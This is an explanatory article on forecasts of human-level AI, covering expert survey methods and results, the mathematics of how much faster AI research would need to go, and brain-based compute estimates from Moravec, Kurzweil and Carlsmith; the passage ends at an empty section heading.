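# Human-level AI within two decades: the case for faster research, what it assumes, and how such forecasts have turned out

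## What is claimed, and the expert surveys it departs from

Human-level artificial intelligence loosely means machines that can do the work people do, about as well as people do it. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s without agreeing on how far off it is. The largest surveys have asked thousands of people who publish AI research when they expect it, and the pooled answer is around the middle of this century. Some forecasters expect it much sooner, usually because they think research is about to speed up, mostly as AI systems do more of it, or because they think less work remains than most researchers suppose. Either belief describes an accelerated research path to human-level AI.

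The size of the disagreement depends a lot on when it is measured. In 2016 a forecast of human-level AI "within two decades" was bold, since surveyed researchers gave it even odds only by 2061. In December 2026 the same words mean 2046, and the best-known survey median is 2047. Accelerated forecasts are now far more extreme. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect AI that can replace the world's best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. Readers therefore can't judge a forecast by its date alone, and also need to know when it was made and exactly what the forecaster thinks will exist by then.

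### The targets

Six finishing lines come up again and again, and they are easy to confuse.

The surveys use two definitions of human-level AI, one based on tasks and the other on occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." This excludes tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and concerns whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would use them. The second, full automation of labor, is the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

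Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but the term broadly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it more precisely as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, the system can cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor.

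The AI Futures Project uses three targets, the first two of which are narrower and defined by an AI company's staffing choices. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would cover all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

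A system that did every desk job as well as the best people in it, but cost three times their wages to run and could not wire a house, would be TED-AI and would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Its cost and its inability to wire a house would each disqualify it as HLMI. The wiring matters when comparing forecasts, because the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 put the electrical wiring of a new home 17 years away. Because the definitions differ, somebody who expects TED-AI in 2028 and somebody who expects HLMI in 2047 disagree by less than the nineteen years between those dates.

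### Terms for measuring progress

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Experimental compute is the computing power a developer uses to test research ideas. A developer can have plenty of one and be short of the other.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computing power through better methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. Suppose a laboratory trains its next model with ten times the FLOP, and its methods have improved enough to match the old model with a third of the FLOP originally used. Effective compute has then grown thirtyfold, with a factor of ten from the additional computing power and a factor of three from better methods.

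To measure capability, forecasters now rely most on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, maintains the standard version, which uses software tasks. In May 2026 it estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. A time horizon has to be reported with its success rate, since any model's horizon is longer at 50% than at 80%.

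The pace of progress is how fast AI capability improves, as a multiple of a stated historical rate. It is easy to confuse with labor uplift, which is how many times more work researchers get done by using AI. Labor uplift is the larger number, because a researcher who writes code three times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

### How AI Impacts gets from answers to a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the main series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents, and the 2022 survey had 738. For the 2023 round, the organizers wrote individually to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal in the previous year, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organizers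 tried to keep people with strong opinions from dominating the sample by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress," paying respondents and sending many reminders. Of those who answered one question, 95% reached the end.

Nobody answers the question "in what year will HLMI arrive?" Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two ways that the organizers assign at random. Half get fixed probabilities: in how many years will the chance be 10%, 50%, 90%? The other half get fixed years: what is the chance within 10 years, 20 years, 40 years? (For full automation of labor the last figure is 50.)

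The analysts then draw a smooth curve through each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$, under which the probability that the milestone has arrived by year $t$ is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx .$$

Each respondent's curve uses the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. For someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years, a curve with $k=1.5$ and $\theta=17$ fits closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points. The individual curves are then averaged year by year, and the headline date is when the averaged curve crosses 50%.

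*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines and rebuilds this method, and it is the best guide to how far the headline dates can be trusted. Some of the problems it identifies turn out to be harmless. For example, a gamma curve has only two parameters, so it cannot always pass through a respondent's three points, and in the worst cases it ignores one of them completely. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through every point, however, the pooled result barely changed.

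A plain average of probabilities changes little if one person says 0.1% instead of 1%. If a colleague says 10%, the average is 5.05% in the first case and 5.5% in the second. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0% and 3.2%. Adamczewski could not use that method on the real data, because so many individual curves sit at practically zero or one that the pooled figure collapses to the same extreme. He calculated that plain averaging treats the HLMI and full-automation answers roughly as if nobody's probability could go below 10% or above 90%. He calls this quite extreme, which seems fair, since half the respondents were explicitly asked for the years when their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

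Adamczewski's preferred summary pools the task and occupation questions and uses the median curve instead of the mean. It gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, so 2073 is not necessarily a better estimate. But his analysis shows that defensible choices made after the survey responses are in can shift the date for a 50% chance by a quarter of a century. He also reports how widely the experts disagreed, which the headline figure leaves out. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%.

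### The dates, and how they moved

In the 2016 survey, the pooled forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. That date moved one year earlier, to 2060, in the 2022 survey, and another thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. The date for a 10% chance was 2027 in the 2023 survey, two years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the obvious explanation for its sooner dates is that researchers saw something that changed their minds. AI Impacts also drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues checked and found that the wider pool had no notable effect. Even with the more conservative question wording, respondents in 2023 gave even odds of human-level AI within 34 years, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

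The thirteen-year shift looks odder beside the same paper's results for 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. The organizers asked about these tasks in both years, and the forecast dates moved earlier by one year on average, with 11 of the 32 moving later. Most of the tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, respondents don't seem to have arrived at the thirteen-year shift by reassessing the remaining work task by task.

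AI Impacts ran a fourth survey, of 1,580 researchers, in December 2024 and released it in September 2026. The title of the announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." The 2047 forecast, still the one widely cited, dates from the fall of 2023 and is probably later than researchers would now give.

### Why two similar targets lie decades apart

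The surveys' forecasts for full automation of labor are hard to take at face value. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for full automation was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier, while the 50% date for HLMI was 2047. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to see which occupation could be left. The gap between the two dates exceeds sixty years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, so it is not a fluke of one sample.

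Adamczewski's tabulation of the untreated 2023 answers shows that curve fitting did not create it either. These are the median replies:

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labor) | 50% | 10% |

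In the left-hand column, respondents asked to name a year put even odds 20 years away, while those asked to name a probability put them 40 years away. The organizers assigned respondents to the two groups at random, so the whole difference comes from the form of the question. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and give the two equal weight, which is reasonable but makes 2047 a compromise between two quite different answers.

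Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap between the columns but don't choose among them. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," so people answering the labor question may have been allowing for wars and collapses. That could explain some of the gap, but it would explain seventy years only if respondents were very gloomy about the next century. They may instead have taken "occupations" to include physical work and "tasks" to mean mental work. Or, despite the wording, they may have considered whether employers would let machines do a job rather than whether machines could do it.

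The most convincing candidate is the run-up to the question. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Anyone who has just spent a minute picturing the hardest job in the world will probably give a later date than someone who has read one abstract sentence. What they wrote down also counts against the theory about physical work. The largest group of answers, 91 of them, fell under computer and mathematical occupations, with the sciences next at 77. (One may suspect that AI researchers are inclined to think their own line of work will go last.)

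The HLMI forecast contains a similar inconsistency. In the same survey, the forecast for solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, in 2050. That is three years after the forecast date for machines doing every task better than people. Different respondents answered the two questions, but a group with a worked-out picture of the future would not give both dates. AI Impacts acknowledges the inconsistency and advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

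How far an accelerated forecast departs from expert opinion therefore depends a good deal on which survey question it is compared with. A forecast of 2035 looks like an ordinary difference of opinion next to 2047, but eccentric next to 2116. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey quote the HLMI date far more often, so the public mostly sees the earlier estimate.

### The LEAP panel

A newer source, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Run by the Forecasting Research Institute, it includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and people often cite its median expert date of 2050 for AGI.

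The survey asked about AGI indirectly, by having panelists forecast whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will *agree* before 2100 that it exists, and if so in which year. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds somewhere in the late 2050s, though this is rough because the figures are medians of separate answers. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

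The institute's write-up also gives two definitions. The main text uses the one given above, with its 90th-percentile professional. A footnote describes a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks," which is much more demanding. The LEAP experts put the target slightly later than the 2023 survey put HLMI, even though both definitions exclude physical work such as plumbing and surgery, which should make it come sooner. These experts may be more cautious, or the requirement that a panel reach agreement may add years.

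Asking forecasters to predict what a panel will say is a recognized technique for questions with no clean answer, but the results are easy to misread, and the institute has misreported its own. In LEAP's first wave, experts on average expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The two are different, because a forecaster could be certain that 23% of panelists will choose that scenario. A critic who writes as titotal helped to expose the error, and a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the institute's correction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also cites a 2023 study by the institute on existential risk, in which different wording changed respondents' estimated probability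 by a factor of 750,000. Very small probabilities are much easier to distort than dates, so the twofold difference in the AI Impacts data is a better guide for AGI forecasts.

Surveys are also at the late end of current forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

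### Polls of people who work on general AI

Most authors at the big conferences work on particular problems in machine learning rather than on general intelligence. In polls, the minority who do work on it have tended to give earlier dates for human-level AI.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people who attended a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked about milestones such as passing the Turing test and doing Nobel-quality science, and asked separately what a large increase in funding would change. Most respondents expected human-level AI within the coming decades, but they disagreed sharply about the order in which AI would reach the milestones. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague, 37% of those polled expected it by 2028. Two years earlier, the AI Impacts respondents had given it a 50% chance of arriving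 by 2061.

These polls are weak evidence about dates. The 2011 sample was small, and neither poll used the HLMI definition, under which machines must do *every* task and do it more cheaply than people. Selection bias is a bigger problem. People rarely devote a career to something they expect to arrive after their death, so a conference on general AI attracts optimists. However, the attendees had thought about the question, unlike many respondents to the larger surveys. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

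### What the date questions leave out

The accelerated forecasts depend mainly on the idea that AI will take over AI research and that this will speed up everything that follows. None of the date questions asks respondents to consider this, to say whether people or AI will be doing the research in 2035, or to assume anything about the growth of computing power or spending. The HLMI instruction even refers to "human scientific activity" continuing. Some respondents may have allowed for AI doing the research when they picked a year, but we can't tell from the answers which ones did.

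AI Impacts asks about feedback separately, and about the period after HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty years. Half of those asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems ever faster, thought it less than 40% likely to be broadly correct. Asking in this order assumes that the acceleration comes after HLMI, whereas the people who forecast 2027 or 2030 expect a good part of it earlier, while machines still can't do everything. Someone could reject the explosion and still expect AI assistants to double the pace of research for a decade before HLMI, but the survey has no way to record that view.

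The closest relevant question, in the 2023 survey, asked how much of the past decade's progress would have been lost if each of five inputs had been halved. Respondents gave every input substantial weight, but thought the falling cost of computing mattered most and that researcher effort and better algorithms mattered least. This would count against the accelerated case, since AI researchers would multiply effort, but the answers probably shouldn't be taken literally. Grace and colleagues saw suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% and exactly 100%, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

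Forecasters give different answers when asked to assume that AI can do research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, describes a pilot study that asked about the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting said 20% and superforecasters said 8%. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% when told to suppose that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. They still thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely even with AI doing research at that level, so their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is not only about whether a forecasting question mentions automation.

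### Who leans which way

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys mostly worry that people anxious about AI are more likely to reply. The organizers' checks suggest that this effect is small, and the clearest bias they could measure on timing has the opposite effect. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, so a fully representative sample would have produced a somewhat earlier date. A larger limitation, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge, is that experts in AI research are not necessarily experts in forecasting it.

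Employees of AI companies tend to expect major advances in AI much sooner than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with American adults. They found that 91% of the staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Over half the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Part of that gap must reflect what the staff see every day, since AI already does far more of their work. But they also chose to join an AI company, and many of them own part of it.

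The same split runs through the research community. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at the frontier laboratories and some at universities. Both camps accepted that AI could come to improve itself, and the academics were more skeptical that explosive growth would follow. Academics have their own reasons to lean late: they usually can't see unreleased models, and a world in which a few companies automate research has little room for their kind of work. Nor is the AI Futures Project a neutral party. Its November update calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier development, and a near date makes that call more urgent. (It would be just as true that people who believe in a near date will naturally call for a pause.)

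None of this shows who is right, and a forecaster's track record is better evidence than their motives. Insiders have been more accurate over the short recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders overestimated it slightly.

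## How much faster would research have to go?

Every accelerated forecast combines a distance with a speed, even when its author states only a date. Let $D$ be the remaining work, in years at today's pace, and let $s(t)$ be the pace $t$ years from now, as a multiple of today's. Human-level AI then arrives after $T$ years, where

$$\int_0^T s(t)\,dt = D .$$

If the pace jumps to a constant $s$ and stays there, $T=D/s$. If it starts at today's level and grows as $e^{kt}$, the integral comes to $(e^{kT}-1)/k$, which gives

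$$T=\frac{\ln(1+kD)}{k}.$$

The most distant survey target is full automation of labor, which the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 put 93 years away, in 2116. Getting there in 20 years would take a constant pace of 93/20, or about 4.7 times the pace of 2023. A pace that grew by about 14% a year ($k\approx 0.13$) would also do it, with research running at 13 times its original pace by the end. In that case, the first ten years would cover only about 20 of the 93 years' worth of work, so anyone who checked on the forecast at the halfway point might well dismiss it.

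HLMI was only 24 years away in the same survey, so reaching it in 20 would take a pace of just 1.2.

The weak point in this arithmetic is $D$. Respondents gave dates rather than estimates of the work remaining at the 2023 pace, and a date already includes a guess about how fast research will go. Most respondents to the same survey thought that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, and some presumably expected that to continue. If a typical respondent expected the pace to rise by 2% a year, the 93 calendar years would contain about 271 years of work at the 2023 pace, and finishing in 20 would take a constant pace of nearly 14 times that of 2023 rather than 4.7 times. An expected slowdown would lower the required pace. The formula is therefore more useful for working out what a forecast implies than for producing one, since a forecaster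 who divides the time to a survey date by an expected speedup may be counting some of the acceleration twice.

Pace also has to be measured in some unit, and METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the pilot study that asked specialists and superforecasters about a threefold pace over two years, uses effective compute. The sample was small, with 8 specialists and 10 superforecasters. Both groups thought a faster buildup of physical computing power was unlikely, and that a speedup would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training. The worked example needs a pace higher than threefold, sustained for twenty years rather than two.

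### Why twice the research is not twice the progress

The simplest way to speed up research is to do more of it. Economists usually model the effect with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. If $A$ is the efficiency of the current methods and $R$ is the research input, then, leaving out a constant that only sets the units,

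$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. $R$ can be the number of researchers, or a combination of researchers and the computing power they use for experiments.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If it were 1, doubling the researchers would double the rate of progress. It is probably lower, because teams duplicate each other's work, and repeating a discovery adds almost nothing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 by default. At that value, doubling the research input speeds up progress by only 32%, and making progress 4.7 times as fast would take about 47 times the input.

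Even this may be too generous for large increases, because the equation allows enough researchers to produce any pace. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit at any given moment, and gives the example of a factory trying to double its productivity. However many engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Training runs have the same problem, since many of their calculations must wait for earlier ones. Better tools for dividing up the work can raise the limit.

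The other exponent, $\beta$, describes how much harder further progress becomes as a field advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their earlier draft (2017) covers crops, medicines, companies and the US economy as a whole, and finds falling research productivity in nearly all of them, though one of two measures for cotton is an exception. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, but growth did not speed up. The US has had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

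Productivity per chip researcher fell quickly because the industry kept adding researchers, which it did because better chips were worth so much. Diminishing returns were weaker in chips than in almost every other case the draft estimated, with a $\beta$ of 0.2 against 3.4 for the economy. Only that one cotton measure had a lower $\beta$. A field can therefore have rapidly falling output per researcher without running out of ideas, and still be an excellent place to spend money.

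### Returns to research

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, the right side of the equation has to stay constant. $R^{\lambda}$ must therefore rise exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so $\lambda$ times the growth rate of inputs equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of efficiency. Writing $g$ for growth rates,

$$g_A = r\,g_R,\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The returns to research, $r$, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which makes $r$ about 0.27.

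Software seems to do better. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research institute that studies trends in AI, reports about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. It found median values above 1 in four other areas of software, including computer vision, but each of those rests on a single data point for output. *GATE* uses 1.25. (The value 1 becomes a threshold when AI supplies the research labor, but has no special importance while people supply it.)

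Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed the US data and came to have serious doubts about these numbers. There are 66 usable yearly observations, but research and productivity rose together so closely that, for telling $\lambda$ and $\beta$ apart, they are worth only about three observations. The data can't rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, under which research has no effect on productivity. If one assumes that research does help, which is hard to doubt, the estimate of $r$ settles at about 0.25, give or take 0.06. The long-run relationship is therefore better established than the effect of a sudden surge in research, which depends on $\lambda$ alone. The 47-fold figure above could easily be wrong by a large factor.

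Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. In that case, some of the progress attributed to researchers in the equation comes from growth in computing power, and adding researchers alone would achieve less than a high $r$ implies.

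### What happens when inputs stop growing

Steady progress requires growing inputs, and holding them constant makes progress fade. With $R$ fixed, the equation has an exact solution in which the growth rate after $t$ years is

$$g(t)=\frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}.$$

In *GATE*, software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year and $\beta$ is 0.32. If research inputs stayed at their initial level, growth would fall to 35% a year after four and a half years and to 22% after ten. Methods would still be improving, but a forecast that extended the original trend would be far too high.

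For the same reason, a single large increase in inputs speeds up research only temporarily. Suppose a field's inputs double every year, and a donor doubles them overnight, after which they keep growing at the old rate. Progress speeds up at once, then slows back toward its former rate as the easier discoveries run out. In the long run, the field ends up one year ahead of where it would have been. To sustain a pace of 4.7 with the same $r$, its inputs would have to grow 4.7 times as fast as before, which means a 25-fold increase every year. No plan for training and hiring people comes close to that, which is a large part of why accelerated forecasts rely so heavily on AI doing the research.

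Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI progress. They assume that experimental compute, rather than the number of researchers, drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing power. They use OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In their projection, AI completes month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed falls in the slow period.

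Their evidence supports one part of the model, the link between training compute and time horizons. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, where methods stay the same and training compute varies, time horizons rose with compute roughly as the model requires, though they leveled off somewhat at the top. The claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress remains an assumption, and it rules out by design the possibility that AI researchers could sustain progress on their own.

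### The part that doesn't speed up

So far $R$ has been a single quantity, but research is a mixture of activities, and a new tool rarely speeds up all of them. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the consequence. If a fraction $f$ of the work goes $S$ times faster and the rest goes no faster, the overall speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/S}.$$

Making half the work ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of $1/(0.5+0.05)$, or about 1.8. Making that half infinitely fast would only double the overall speed. A tool that makes work ten times faster would have to cover 87% of research to make the whole 4.7 times faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this rule, Amdahl's law, to science in general, where the slow part includes building telescopes, collecting samples from the ocean floor and certifying that aircraft are safe. AI research has less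 of this slow work than most sciences, but it still has to wait for experiments.

In this example, using the tool on more of the work speeds up research more than making the tool faster. Improving it from ten times to a hundred times faster on half the work raises the overall speedup from 1.8 times to just under 2, while extending the tenfold tool to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar result in a more general model, where a small improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress in proportion to their share of research spending. That share shrinks as the machines improve, unless they also take over more tasks.

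Amdahl's law is probably too strict for AI research, since it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When one activity becomes faster, people tend to do more of it and use it to replace some of the rest. For example, a researcher who can write code quickly might run five rough experiments instead of spending a week thinking about which one to run. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half the job and the other half were a strict bottleneck, producing more than twice the code would have been pointless. Under a standard formula that allows some substitution, the researchers' total output would be $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8, times as high, compared with 1.8 times under Amdahl's law. The amount of useful code may have grown less than eightfold, however, and Kwa's central estimate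 is about 2.5 times.

That figure is labor uplift, and converting it to the pace of progress takes two more steps. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, works through them for a company whose staff do everything four times faster. Compute for experiments has not grown to match, so research speeds up by a factor of roughly $4^{0.55}$, or 2.15. Only about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

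By the same calculation, a pace of 3 would require staff to work about 12 times faster, and a pace of 4.7 about 30 times faster, which is the edge of the range where Redwood Research expects the formula to hold. The exponent is a guess. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so staff working four times faster could mean a pace from 1.3 to 2.1. Quadrupling the headcount instead would achieve much less, because of the duplication that $\lambda$ describes.

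### Three ways to shorten a forecast

A forecaster can reach an earlier date by arguing that less work remains, that research will get more inputs, or that each unit of input will produce more progress.

Roadmaps based on the brain mostly reduce the estimate of the work remaining. A biological anchor replaces the open question of what is missing with an amount of computing power, and whole-brain emulation replaces the search for a theory of intelligence with copying a brain that already works. People who think that current methods need only a few more ideas are also arguing for a small $D$. Forecasts based on rising investment and larger data centers rely on more inputs, which must keep growing. Better research tools and choices of experiment increase the progress from each unit of input. AI that does research could count as more input or as more progress per human researcher, but a forecast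 shouldn't include it as both.

An error in the estimate of remaining work matters much less if research keeps accelerating than if its pace stays constant. At a constant pace, halving the remaining work halves the wait. If the pace grows by 14% a year, halving the 93 years of work shortens the wait only from 20 years to 15, and doubling it lengthens the wait only to 25.

The most extreme current forecasts seem to depend on little work being left as well as on fast research. The AI Futures Project thinks TED-AI could well arrive before 2028, while the 2023 survey date for HLMI is still about 20 years away. To fit those 20 years into the 13 months from the start of December 2026 to the end of 2027, research would have to go about 18 times as fast on average. Some of the difference comes from TED-AI being an easier target than HLMI. Most of the rest is probably a disagreement about how much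 work was left.

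## Roadmaps that measure or copy the brain

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, and forecasters have used it in two ways to judge how much work remains. Some estimate how much computing a brain does, or how much computing it took to produce one, and work out when computers will catch up. Others want to copy the brain into software, cell by cell. Neither approach seems to require explaining what intelligence consists of.

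### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the classic estimate in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and revised it ten years later. He began with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, counts about a million detections of edges or motion in each image, and about ten images a second. A program needs roughly 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

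$$10^6\times 100\times 10=10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ for the whole.

Multiplying by size is the shaky step, since it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic millimeter as the retina does. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by only five years. Moravec's 1988 estimate was ten times lower, at $10^{13}$. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts that he expected supercomputers to reach that figure around 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

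Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, counted connections instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection. That comes to $2\times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to manage by about 2020. He thought researchers would get the software largely by scanning brains and working out how they operate, and he allowed most of another decade for this, which put human-level AI in 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) keeps that date. Its more famous date is 2045, when Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence.

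Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. Japan's Earth Simulator passed $10^{13}$ operations per second in 2002, eight years earlier than he had forecast, and by 2022 a graphics card costing $1,600 came close to $10^{14}$. Neither brought human-level AI. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's claim that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Hanson asked whose computer mattered, and argued that if it was the typical researcher's, a laboratory could speed up progress by firing most of its staff and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec also said that intuitive intelligence would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as computing power. He was right, but no one had a way to supply that knowledge until developers began training models on the text of the internet.

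### How much computing a brain does

The most careful estimate of this kind is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One counts the signals that pass between neurons, and another scales up from tasks that computers already do, as Moravec did. The other two estimate limits from the energy the brain has available for computing and from how much information its parts can exchange.

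The range people usually quote comes from counting signals between neurons. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is between about $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software.

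A single high-end AI chip now reaches about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at the low precision that neural networks use. If Carlsmith is roughly right, a company with 100,000 such chips already has enough hardware to run tens of thousands of minds, but does not yet have the minds to run. Estimates of the computing needed to produce a mind are therefore now much more useful for predicting when one will arrive than estimates of the computing needed to run one.

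### What it would take to train a mind

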